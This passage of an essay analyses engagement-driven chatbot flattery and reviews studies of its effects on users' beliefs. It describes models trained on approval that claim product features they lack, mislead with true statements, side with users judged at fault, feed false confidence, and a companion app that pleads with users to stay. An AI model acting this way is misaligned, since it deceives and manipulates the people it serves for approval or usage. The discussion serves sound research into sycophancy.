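A choice is better evidence of what a user wants when the chatbot has had less chance to influence it. A user who selects a friendly tone in the settings has told the provider what he wants, and training the model to follow that setting directly serves his goal. But choosing a friendly tone doesn't mean he wants to be told that a bad plan is good.

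### Whether users tire of empty flattery

Some defenders would concede that flattery keeps users in the short term but argue that they eventually leave because they get bored of praise or discover that a plan the chatbot praised was a bad one. A provider that pursues long-run retention would then have to be useful. OpenAI appeals to something like this when it says it is improving how it measures usefulness over the long term, and not just whether users liked an answer in the moment.

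Some evidence suggests that novelty fades. Guingrich and Graziano describe a 2021 study by Croes and Antheunis in which 118 people had seven short conversations with a chatbot called Mitsuku over three weeks and felt less drawn to it over time. Current chatbots are far more capable than Mitsuku and can remember and refer back to details of a user's life, so people may take longer to tire of them.

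More importantly, harm drives users away only if they notice it and blame the chatbot. Suppose a candid chatbot loses 10 per cent of its remaining users each month, many of them because they dislike criticism. A flattering one loses 5 per cent for ordinary reasons, plus 2 per cent who find out that its praise misled them. After a year the candid chatbot has kept 28 of every 100 users and the flattering one 42. The flattering chatbot would keep fewer users in the long run only if more than about 5 per cent left each month because they found out it had misled them. Many may not find out. If a chatbot praises someone's plan for a restaurant, the restaurant can take a couple of years to fail, and the owner may blame the rent. Someone whose companion chatbot always takes her side in quarrels with her sister may never learn that she was in the wrong.

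Long-run retention is still a better target than heart reactions or minutes of use, since it at least allows time for users to discover that a chatbot's advice was bad and leave. But it only discourages flattery that users recognize, so a provider can retain them while continuing to flatter them in ways they don't notice.

### A founder who distrusts engagement

Kuyda launched Replika in 2017, ran it until early 2025 and remains an adviser. She thinks companion apps can help end the epidemic of loneliness, but she doesn't accept engagement as proof that they do. In an interview with Fortune (2023), she said Replika made its money from subscriptions and so did not try to maximise engagement. She said it tried to monitor whether users reported feeling happier or less lonely, and nudged them to go out and meet people. She called it "really dangerous" that some competitors simply tried to keep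 users on the app for as long as possible.

By August 2025 she was going further. According to TBPN Digest (2025), an unofficial summary of an interview, she said Replika's goal was human flourishing, including close relationships and a sense of purpose, rather than retention or time in the app. She also wanted to ban advertising in AI companions because it rewards companies for maximising engagement.

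But a company that sells subscriptions still profits from making people attached, since attached users keep paying. A former OpenAI researcher told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal tendencies.

Asking users whether they feel better is an improvement on counting their visits, but it can also mislead. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, people who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say it had helped their relationships, but their scores on a broader questionnaire about their social health were no better than other participants'.

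Kuyda told Rödder that companion apps carry a big risk and that their founders bear the responsibility. Yet she opposed legal regulation and wanted the industry to develop standards with researchers. This is hard to reconcile with her call to ban advertising, unless she expects companies to give it up voluntarily. Her complaint about competitors is a reason to doubt they would, since the companies that profit most from engagement would have the most to lose by agreeing.

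## The view that it is a third kind of influence

The competitors that Kuyda complained about wanted people to stay on their apps for as long as possible. As far as anyone knows, they didn't care what users believed or whether it was true. A persuader wants people to hold a certain belief, and a tool that empowers people has to be accurate. On this view, a provider that seeks only usage is indifferent to both belief and accuracy, so it exercises a third kind of influence, called indifferent influence.

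### Three goals as formulas

Take the town's bus lane again. Let *b* be a resident's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the lane is safe after reading a chatbot's answer. Let *t* be the confidence that the provider wants the resident to have, *e* the confidence that the evidence supports, and *U* the amount of use that follows. Each system looks for the answer that makes its formula as large as possible:

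| System | What it maximises | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The council's chatbot, built to convince residents | $-(b - t)^2$ | Evidence and usage |
| A research assistant trained for accuracy | $-(b - e)^2$ | Target and usage |
| A companion app tuned for usage | $U$ | Target and evidence |

The council wants everyone to be certain that the lane is safe, so *t* is 1. If the accident figures support 70 per cent confidence, the research assistant tries to bring both Amira, who starts at 90 per cent, and Ben, who starts at 20, to 70. (Epistemic empowerment also means that they can judge the next question better by themselves, which this formula leaves out.)

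The missing terms determine what would change each system's answer. Worse accident figures would lower *e* and change the research assistant's answer, but not the council chatbot's. If the council decided to scrap the lane, *t* would fall to 0 and its chatbot would start calling the lane dangerous. The companion app would change its answer only if users began to react differently. Facts can still affect its answer indirectly, if users notice a mistake and leave.

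Few providers are indifferent to this degree. OpenAI, for example, also rewards its models for correct answers. A mixed goal might look like this, where λ is the weight that the provider puts on accuracy:

$$U - \lambda\,(b - e)^2$$

Suppose the evidence gives the man's restaurant plan a 20 per cent chance of success. A candid reply leaves him 30 per cent confident, with a 0.30 probability of returning. A flattering reply leaves him 80 per cent confident, with a 0.36 probability of returning. The squared errors in his confidence are 0.01 and 0.36, so flattery raises the probability of return by 0.06 and the accuracy penalty by 0.35λ. Flattery scores higher whenever λ is below about 0.17, so a provider can care somewhat about the truth and still end up with a chatbot that flatters.

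### Speech that ignores the truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* (1986) made indifference to truth a topic in its own right. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) take from it the idea that bullshit is speech meant to affect what people believe, without regard for whether it is true. They add that in a later book Frankfurt described bullshitters as pretending merely to pass on information.

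This captures only half of what distinguishes the usage-seeking provider. The council's chatbot is also bullshitting if it calls the lane safe whatever the accident figures show, since *e* is missing from its formula too. But Frankfurt's bullshitter may care a great deal about what his audience ends up thinking, and the companion app's provider does not. Indifferent influence therefore requires indifference to what the audience ends up thinking, as well as the indifference to truth that Frankfurt describes.

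Eylon and Heyd (2008), in *Flattery*, explain why this indifference spoils even accurate praise. Someone who flatters for gain would have given a false compliment just as readily if it had been useful, so even a true one conveys no knowledge. They say that a compliment given for gain loses its value as a compliment, whereas a hundred gold coins given as a bribe are still worth the same. They also say that a flatterer who doesn't know his own motives is unreliable in the same way. The argument is therefore easier to apply to a chatbot, since it doesn't depend on whether the model intends anything.

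Their claim is a little too strong for a provider with a mixed goal. Suppose half of all business plans are good, and a chatbot praises 90 per cent of the good ones and 80 per cent of the bad ones. A praised plan then has about a 53 per cent chance of being good, compared with 50 per cent for any plan. The man learns something from the praise, but hardly enough to justify risking his savings.

Eylon and Heyd also think that flattery corrupts the person who receives it. They trace this to Plato, for whom the flatterer aims at pleasure, ignores what is good for the other person, and offers a substitute easily confused with the real thing. Vain people are susceptible, but so are trusting people, because it is reasonable to care about the honest opinion of a competent judge. Suspicion isn't a reliable defence. In Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, Decius flatters Caesar by saying that Caesar hates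 flatterers, and a chatbot could similarly congratulate a user on wanting blunt feedback.

### Measuring indifference to truth

Liang and colleagues tried to measure how far a language model's claims depend on what it takes to be true. They ask the model a multiple-choice question about a statement and record the probability *p* that it gives to the statement being true. This is their estimate of its belief. They then record whether the model, when talking to a user, claims that the statement is true (*y* = 1) or false (*y* = 0). Their Bullshit Index is

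$$BI = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, μ₀ its average belief in those it claims are false, σ the standard deviation of its beliefs, *q* the share of statements it claims are true, and *r* the correlation between belief and claim.

Suppose a shop's assistant gives five televisions a 90 per cent chance of having a certain feature and another five a 10 per cent chance. If it claims the feature for the first five only, *r* is 1 and the index is 0. If it also claims the feature for three of the unlikely ones, μ₁ falls to 0.6, μ₀ stays at 0.1, and *r* and the index are both 0.5. An assistant that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would have an *r* of −1, so its index would also be 0. A consistent liar has to keep track of the truth in order to avoid it, so he isn't indifferent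 to it. An honest mistake doesn't raise the index either.

The main experiment used a simulated shop in which customers could see only the prices of three products. The researchers varied what the assistant knew about the cheapest one. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback that rewarded customer satisfaction. For Llama-3-8b, a small model from Meta, the share of cases in which the assistant claimed that the product had the feature the customer wanted changed as follows:

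| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth rather than confused about it. Customers' ratings improved at the same time, and more than 80 per cent of replies received the top score.

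In one conversation, a customer insisted on an OLED screen, but the assistant's information didn't specify the panel type for two of the three televisions. Before training, a small Llama model told the customer this. After training, it said that those two could potentially deliver deeper blacks and more vibrant colours, the qualities people want from OLED.

Training also made paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, more harmful. An assistant palters if it mentions an investment fund's strong past returns and omits the high risk. In a regression on the quality of customers' decisions, the harm associated with paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89, while the harm from unsupported claims hardly changed. A provider that checked only for false statements would miss much of this harm.

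The models in this experiment were small and are now old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to newer, larger models. Liang and colleagues also report indexes of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, but they calculated these only from scenarios in which the assistant had bad news to give. If a model's beliefs barely vary across such scenarios, the correlation could be low even if the model is fairly honest. Their human raters rarely agreed on what counted as paltering or empty rhetoric, but the rates of false claims in the table don't depend on those judgments.

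The experiment rewarded satisfaction, not return visits, so it shows that training for approval can make a model indifferent to truth without anyone choosing a belief for it to promote. A high index wouldn't rule out that a provider is promoting a particular belief, since the council's chatbot could score just as high. Indifferent influence becomes the likelier explanation if the claims don't depend on the model's own beliefs and also change with the user's stated opinion.

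### Careless influence and hidden influence

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be secret, and Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, thinks it doesn't. On his account, a manipulator uses some method to try to make someone do, think or feel something, and disregards whether the method reveals any reasons the person may have for doing so. By this definition, a notification is manipulative if an app's designers chose it purely to raise engagement, but not if they chose it because it shows users a reason to open the app.

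Klenk first called this careless influence. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) he renamed it the indifference view, because "careless" suggested laziness, and a manipulator may plan carefully. He also based his account on the function of the influence rather than the manipulator's intention. A hard-to-cancel subscription has the function of locking customers in, even if no individual designer wanted that. Likewise, he says, software that recommends videos to keep people watching can be manipulative whatever its designers intended, because it selects videos without regard to showing users their reasons.

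Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Online Manipulation* that manipulation is hidden influence, which exploits people's weaknesses to steer their decisions in ways they don't understand. Suppose you love martinis but ought not to drink. If your friends parade martinis in front of you, you can see what they are doing and take it into account, so they aren't manipulating you. But they are if they quietly post articles about calories where you will see them, even if you agree that you shouldn't drink.

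Klenk's counterexamples involve manipulation that is done openly. In one, which he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. Susser and colleagues reply that if a person can't resist such pressure, it is coercion, and if she can but doesn't, she has acted on bad reasons. Klenk's deeper objection is that their view makes manipulation depend on the victim, since the same act stops being manipulation once she sees through it. He fears that this would lead governments to educate the public when they ought to regulate the manipulators.

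Klenk's view is better for classifying providers. If two people receive the same flattery from the same model, and only one knows that companies train chatbots to bring users back, it would be strange if the company were manipulating only the person who didn't know. But Susser and colleagues better explain why disclosure is useful, because a user who knows about the influence can try to discount it. Their view also covers many informed users, since people can know that chatbots flatter without knowing which sentences are flattery.

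A drawback of Klenk's view is that it counts politicians as manipulative if they give voters sound arguments only because sound arguments win elections. Likewise, a provider that explained lab results accurately only because accuracy kept subscribers would be manipulating them. Klenk accepts that his definition covers a great deal, including much of parenting and selling, and says that manipulation need not be wrong. A defender of the third category can therefore use his idea of indifference, but needs a further argument to show that anyone has done something wrong.

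The politician also wants people to hold a particular belief, so Klenk's category is wider than indifferent influence. *The Rise of Digital Manipulation*, a post in the same series as Klenk's, makes the related warning that a mental-health assistant that appeals to social stereotypes may be neither persuading nor coercing its patients, but this doesn't show that it is manipulating them, because many kinds of influence lie between persuasion and coercion.

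### Flattery and the plea not to leave

Indifferent influence comes in two versions, which need different remedies. In the first, carelessness about belief, the chatbot's replies change what people think in ways that help bring them back, and the provider doesn't care which beliefs have that effect. Flattering the man about his restaurant plan fits this version if he returns because he has become surer of the plan.

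The other is exploitation of a need or habit, in which belief hardly matters. Suppose the woman who meant to chat for ten minutes types goodnight, and her companion app begs her not to go yet. She knows it is software, and she may well still think that she ought to sleep. She stays because leaving feels unkind, or because she is lonely and someone has asked her to stay. (If she stays because she thinks the app will be sad without her, the plea relies on a false belief too, and the case is mixed.)

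Susser and colleagues describe something similar at Uber. When drivers tried to log out, the app might tell them that demand was very high, or that they were ten dollars short of earning $330 that day. The second message could be true. If it worked, it did so because people dislike stopping just before a goal, even an arbitrary one. A companion article by the same three researchers, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), includes targeting and exploiting such vulnerabilities in its definition of online manipulation. The drivers could read the message, so the only thing that might have been hidden from them was how it influenced them.

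The mixed formula shows why the difference matters. Raising λ, the weight on accuracy, eventually stops the flattery, because flattery leaves the man with a less accurate belief. But if a plain goodnight and a plea leave the woman's beliefs equally accurate, the accuracy term is the same for both, and the plea scores higher whenever it produces more usage, however large λ is. A company could therefore make its chatbot scrupulously honest and still have it beg people to stay. To prevent that, the company would have to give weight to something else, such as whether the user had wanted to stop.

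### Whether it is only persuasion with a vaguer aim

A critic could say that the third category merely redescribes persuasion, because the provider still changes beliefs to serve its own aim, even if that aim is less specific than the council's.

The best reply is to ask what the provider would give up to change a belief if usage stayed the same. The council would spend money to make Ben think the lane is safe even if he never opened its chatbot again. The companion app's provider would spend nothing to change his mind about the lane, or even to make him think well of the chatbot, if he would use it just as much either way. So the provider doesn't aim to make him believe the chatbot is worth consulting in the way that the council aims to make him believe the lane is safe.

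The problem with this reply is that many ordinary persuaders would also fail the test. A shoe company that could hold its sales fixed wouldn't pay to improve anyone's opinion of its shoes, yet its advertisements are plainly persuasion. The difference is that the shoe company picks a belief beforehand and promotes it to everyone, whereas the chatbot provider lets users' reactions determine which belief each of them hears. A rival can therefore answer the shoe company's claim in public, but has no single claim to answer when a chatbot tells every user something different.

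The objection succeeds against the exclusive version of the view, which says that engagement-driven flattery can't also be persuasion. If persuasion includes any use of belief as a means to an end, flattery that works through belief is both persuasion and the third kind of influence. The plea to stay is harder for the critic to classify as persuasion, because it qualifies only under a definition as broad as Fogg's, which doesn't require any change of belief.

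### Whether a provider that knows can still be indifferent

A company may not realise at first that training a chatbot to increase usage makes people more confident in bad plans. The critic says that once its own researchers have told it, the company can no longer claim to be indifferent to what users believe, because carrying on means choosing the false beliefs as well as the visits.

Knowing about an effect is different from aiming at it, however. A factory owner who learns that his smoke dirties the neighbours' washing, and keeps the furnace running, still doesn't want the washing to be dirty. He is more blameworthy than before, because he now disregards something he knows about. Similarly, a provider may have been merely ignorant before it knew of an effect, but if it carries on once it knows, it is more clearly indifferent. Klenk cites Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, who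 said that the company had known it was exploiting a vulnerability in human psychology. He said its guiding question was how to consume as much of people's time and attention as possible. Knowing about the vulnerability didn't make Facebook want its users to hold any particular opinion.

Vidotto, of the University of Padua, gives some support to this reply in a comment in *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*. He argues that misleading chatbot output is better explained by structure than by intent, for example by training that rewards plausible and persuasive answers, and that overseers should look for the mechanism rather than try to infer anyone's intent. He is writing about distortion in disputed areas of knowledge, but his advice also applies to usage. A company that understands the mechanism and leaves it in place has still made a decision, so the structural explanation shouldn't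 excuse it.

A provider can stop being indifferent to what users believe by acting on what it knows. If it refuses to release models that flatter, as OpenAI promised after April 2025, it gives accuracy some weight in choosing what to release. Or suppose a companion app's analysts find that users who think nobody else understands them return twice as often, and a manager asks for replies that make more users think so. The company then has a belief target, so it is no longer indifferent either.

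## Whether flattery changes what people believe

A man who is told by a chatbot that his restaurant plan is brilliant may enjoy the compliment without thinking any better of the plan. If most people react this way, the argument that engagement-driven flattery is persuasion fails. The view that it serves users becomes more plausible, since they get something they like without any harm to their judgment.

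If flattery does change beliefs, the direction of the change also matters. Flattery might make people on both sides of a question more certain of their views. Indifferent influence could easily have this effect, and the narrow reading of the user-versus-provider test would miss it.

### Two users who drift apart

Carla is 60 per cent confident that the town's new bus lane is safe, and Dev is 40 per cent confident. Each tells a chatbot which way they lean, and it agrees. Its agreement carries no information, since it would have agreed with the opposite opinion just as readily. But Carla and Dev don't know this. They assume that the chatbot is twice as likely to give an answer if it is true as if it is false, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio of 2. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, then doubles the odds of whatever each of them already leaned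 toward:

$$\text{new odds} = 2 \times \text{old odds}$$

Carla's odds that the lane is safe are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. They rise to 3, which is a probability of 0.75. Dev's odds that the lane is dangerous also rise from 1.5 to 3, so his confidence that it is safe falls to 0.25. A second exchange doubles the odds again:

| Exchanges | Carla | Dev | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
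| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Someone who looked only at the average opinion would conclude that the chatbot had no effect. The average stays at 0.50 because Carla and Dev start equally far from it. If they had started at 0.80 and 0.40, the average would have fallen from 0.60 to about 0.57 after one exchange, but that shift would depend on where the users started, not on what the provider wanted them to think.

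### How an ideal reasoner goes wrong

Carla and Dev mistakenly treat worthless agreement as evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, by Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths, shows that a user can make this mistake even if their reasoning is otherwise perfect.

In their model, a user has some initial evidence *d*₀, settles on a hypothesis *h\** and tells the chatbot about it. An honest chatbot would reply with an example from the real world. The sycophantic one replies with an example *d*₁ of the sort she would see if *h\** were true. She takes it for an honest example and updates by Bayes' rule. The model also assumes that she states each hypothesis as often as her confidence in it warrants, so a user who is 60 per cent sure that the lane is safe says so six times in ten. For any hypothesis *h*, Batista and Griffiths then prove that

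$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\big] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

The user's confidence after the exchange, averaged over everything she might say and every example she might get back, equals her confidence before it. The chatbot's examples reflect her beliefs, so on average they follow the pattern she already expected and can't bring her any closer to the truth.

Suppose a chatbot gives each user either a reassuring or an alarming report about a bus lane. If the lane is safe, two-thirds of honest reports are reassuring, and if it is dangerous, one-third are. A flattering chatbot instead chooses each report as if the user's stated view were true. Take 100 users who are each 60 per cent confident that the lane is safe. Sixty say it is safe, and 40 of those get a reassuring report. The other 40 say it is dangerous, and about 13 of those get a reassuring report. If users treat the reports as honest,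 the roughly 53 who are reassured become 75 per cent confident and the other 47 or so fall to 43 per cent, so the average is still 60 per cent. If the lane is safe, an honest chatbot would have given about 67 users a reassuring report and raised the average to 64 per cent.

Individual users become more certain over repeated exchanges. Because their average belief can't change, about 60 of the 100 end up nearly certain that the lane is safe and about 40 nearly certain that it is dangerous. The split would be the same whether the lane was actually safe or dangerous.

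*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates such conversations over 100 rounds. In its example, a woman starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that vaccines are safe. In each round she states an opinion, and the chatbot privately sees two news items and tells her about one. With probability π it flatters her by choosing the item that best supports what she just said, inventing one if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. Each real item has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing toward the truth, which is that vaccines are safe.

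The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations for each of several values of π and counted how many users ever became 99 per cent confident that vaccines are dangerous. This almost never happened when π was 0 but happened in half of the conversations when π was 1, and even a π of 0.1 made it significantly more common. A chatbot that invented news at random, regardless of the user's opinion, did less harm at every value of π. The simulated flatterer had no goal of convincing users either way, and many became just as certain of the truth.

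A chatbot that reports only true items can mislead her too, though less often. If vaccines are safe, the chance that at least one of the day's two items is alarming is 1 − (3/5)², or 64 per cent. So when she voices a doubt, a truthful flatterer can support it on 64 per cent of days, whereas an impartial chatbot would report something alarming on 40 per cent. While she doubts vaccines, the flatterer's news is therefore close to what she would expect if they were dangerous, which is alarming news 60 per cent of the time. A provider could not prevent this just by eliminating false statements.

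In both models the chatbot is the user's only source of new evidence, and at first she doesn't know how it chooses what to tell her. Real people read newspapers, talk to friends and ignore much of what software tells them. The models show that a user can become falsely confident without being stupid or engaging in wishful thinking. Experiments are needed to measure how much false confidence real chatbots cause.

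### A guessing game

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people with a version of a game that psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Players see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. In this version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even. GPT-5.1 showed each player two more sequences, and after every sequence players gave their best guess and rated its chance of being right from 0 to 100. Many people start with a guess that is too narrow, such as "even numbers that go up by two". A player with this guess learns nothing from 8-10-12 but has to revise it after seeing 2-8-14.

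| How the chatbot chose sequences | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list that fits the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Players did about as badly with GPT-5.1 when it had no special instructions as when it was told to confirm their guesses. Without special instructions, its players were five times less likely to find the rule than those who saw random sequences, and they finished slightly more confident. The difference between these players and those who saw contradicting sequences was only just significant on a one-sided test, and the difference between confirming and contradicting sequences wasn't significant. More players dropped out before the final rating when the sequences were random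 (16 per cent, against 2 per cent with confirming ones), so the large fall in confidence is somewhat uncertain.

In a fifth version, the researchers told the chatbot to praise players enthusiastically but gave it no instructions on how to choose sequences. Of those players, 11.8 per cent found the rule, no worse than with the unmodified chatbot. The damage therefore seems to have come from the choice of examples and not from compliments. Batista and Griffiths suggest that training on human approval may explain why GPT-5.1 chose confirming examples, but they also suggest that it may have treated a player's guess as a request to check it, which would have little to do with pleasing anyone.

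People have little reason to care about a rule for even numbers, and the median player finished in 5.4 minutes. People have stronger opinions about their families and politics, which could make those opinions harder to change or make agreement more welcome.

### Quarrels

Cheng and colleagues began with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault, but eleven leading chatbot models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of these cases on average.

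They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a flattering or a critical chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the estimated effect of flattery compared with criticism, on scales from 1 to 7, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets:

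| | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated source varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Likelihood of using the source again | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

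These are large effects for one short exchange, although they were about half as large for real conflicts as for the imagined ones in the first experiment. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of people who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received flattery. How right people felt depended on whether the reply took their side, while a warm, humanlike tone made no significant difference.

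However, the experiments had no neutral condition, so the difference between the groups could have come from criticism lowering people's belief that they were right rather than flattery raising it. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. No one knows who was at fault in the real conflicts either, so the people who became surer of themselves in the live chat weren't necessarily wrong.

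On average, participants who were flattered ended up surer that they had been in the right than those who were criticised. Flattery can still move people in different directions, because "I was right" is a different belief for each person. If two sisters each took the same quarrel to a flattering chatbot, both could come away convinced that the other should apologise.

### Politics

Political questions make it easier to see which way flattery moves beliefs, because people start on opposite sides of the same issue. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Brief conversations with a chatbot that affirmed people's views made their attitudes more extreme and more certain. Conversations with a chatbot that challenged their views had the opposite effect.

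*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments. In the first, researchers assigned 1,083 Americans to discuss gun control with GPT-4o, which they instructed to affirm participants' views, instructed to question them, or gave no instructions. A control group chatted with it about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare with GPT-5, and the third added Claude and Gemini. The researchers kept the numbers of Democrats and Republicans roughly equal. If both groups become more extreme, they move apart, as Carla and Dev do.

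The third experiment also separated two things that flattering chatbots usually do together. Some versions gave facts that supported the user's opinion, and others only validated it. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in extremity and certainty, whereas validation accounted for most of people's enjoyment. This is a problem for the view that engagement-driven flattery is persuasion, because that view requires replies to bring users back by changing their beliefs. A provider that selected for enjoyment might get a chatbot that compliments its users without changing their political views.

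This is only a limited problem, though, because enjoying one conversation is different from coming back the next week. Attitudes to gun control may also respond to different things than beliefs about oneself. The flattering chatbots made people rate themselves further above average in traits such as intelligence and empathy, and someone who believes a chatbot recognises their intelligence might come back to it.

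### Ordinary chatbots can bring people closer together

Rathje and colleagues got their clearest results from chatbots they had told to agree or disagree. With standard models, they found no effect on political attitudes, according to Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which makes a similar point about Cheng and colleagues. Comparing a flattering chatbot with a critical one doesn't show how either compares with having no chatbot.

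Conlon and Schwardmann therefore included people who made their decisions alone. Their 1,500 participants each faced ten of thirty tasks, such as forecasting the stock market, dividing money with a stranger or judging a public policy. After reading about a task, participants said which way they were leaning. Before making their choice, they chatted with an ordinary chatbot, with one the researchers had told to be more sycophantic, or with neither. The researchers measured polarisation as the distance between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions.

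The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63 per cent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet it brought the two groups' choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chatbot. It significantly reduced polarisation in ten of the thirty tasks and increased it in one. On tasks with a correct answer, it also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Before publishing, Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 per cent expected more polarisation.

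The most likely explanation is that the chatbot told people things they hadn't considered, and this outweighed the flattery. Someone who leans toward keeping all the money may hear four arguments for keeping it and two for sharing it. If he had already thought of the four, only the two for sharing are new to him. Batista and Griffiths's model leaves this out because its sycophantic chatbot never volunteers evidence from outside the user's hypothesis.

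Flattery still had an effect. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together significantly less than the ordinary one did, and left them about as far apart as those who hadn't chatted. The persuasion view compares a chatbot tuned to flatter with an otherwise identical one, and on that comparison its prediction holds up. But the results contradict a more sweeping claim, that talking to today's chatbots generally makes people more extreme. They also help the view that flattery serves the user, at least a little, because a somewhat flattering adviser left people better informed than no adviser. (A candid one might have left them better informed still, but Conlon and Schwardmann's main comparison doesn't include one.)

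Most of these tasks had little to do with the participants' own lives. Someone deciding how much money to send a stranger has less at stake than someone who wants to hear that he treated his brother fairly, so the results don't overturn those of Cheng and colleagues.

Other studies have found little change in opinion. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed social media moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers gave the model no special instructions, told it to put accuracy before agreement, or told it to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. The instructions had no significant effect on how often people changed their opinions, but people who talked with the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose some confidence than those who talked with the version without special instructions.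 With only about fifty people per version, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Conlon and Schwardmann also cite an experiment by Sun and Wang in which attitudes to self-driving cars stayed largely the same after conversations with an agreeable chatbot.

The lost confidence in Naveed and Fain's study suggests that a chatbot can also affect what people believe by withholding a doubt that a more candid one would have raised. The man with the restaurant plan may leave the conversation as confident as he arrived, and a before-and-after survey would show no change. But the flattery has still harmed him if a candid reply would have made him hesitate, and failing to correct an overconfident user's belief can do as much harm as creating it.

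Cheng's and Rathje's participants preferred flattery to criticism. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the extra-sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain's participants rated neither sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary model, though they found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying. Users seem to dislike being contradicted more than they want additional praise. If so, a provider that tunes for approval has little reason to make its chatbot more flattering than it is today, and some reason not to make it much less flattering.

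### Users who notice the flattery

People can usually recognise flattery when asked to look for it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than less sycophantic ones. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating for the highly sycophantic chatbots was higher than about 99 per cent of the ratings for the others.

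People can notice that a chatbot is agreeable without discounting what it claims. Rathje and colleagues found that people considered the flattering chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. Cheng's participants often called flattering models objective, fair or honest, and in one experiment those who thought the adviser more objective were also more strongly affected. This is understandable, since an adviser who agrees with people who already think they are right will seem more accurate to them than one who disagrees.

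In the same experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but flattery influenced them just as much. However, the label told them only who had supposedly written the reply. A warning that the reply was meant to please them might have done more to reduce its influence.

Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who had received such a warning. She knew exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses what to tell her, but had to work out during the conversation how often this one was flattering her. She became falsely certain much less often than the user who suspected nothing. But when the chatbot flattered her in 10 to 50 per cent of rounds, she still became falsely certain significantly more often than with an impartial one. At 60 per cent and above, the risk fell because the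 pattern was so obvious that she stopped believing the chatbot. A chatbot that flattered her only with true items was harder to detect and misled her more often than one that also made things up.

A chatbot that flatters moderately may mislead an alert user more than one that flatters shamelessly. This fits the reception of GPT-4o's April update. People laughed at its most extravagant praise, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

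Real users vary more than simulated ones. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* cites experiments in which people trusted a very friendly chatbot less when it agreed with them, because the combination seemed inauthentic or manipulative. Chandra and colleagues cite other studies in which some users who detected flattery became sceptical, while others accepted and even liked it. They also note that two men whose delusions were widely reported had come to suspect their chatbots of flattery but kept believing them.

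### Longer use and newer models

Cheng's participants chatted for eight turns, and Naveed and Fain's for at most seven on each topic. Both teams asked participants for their judgments right after the conversation. Someone who uses a companion app may talk with it every evening for a year, so it matters greatly whether the effects of one conversation last until the next.

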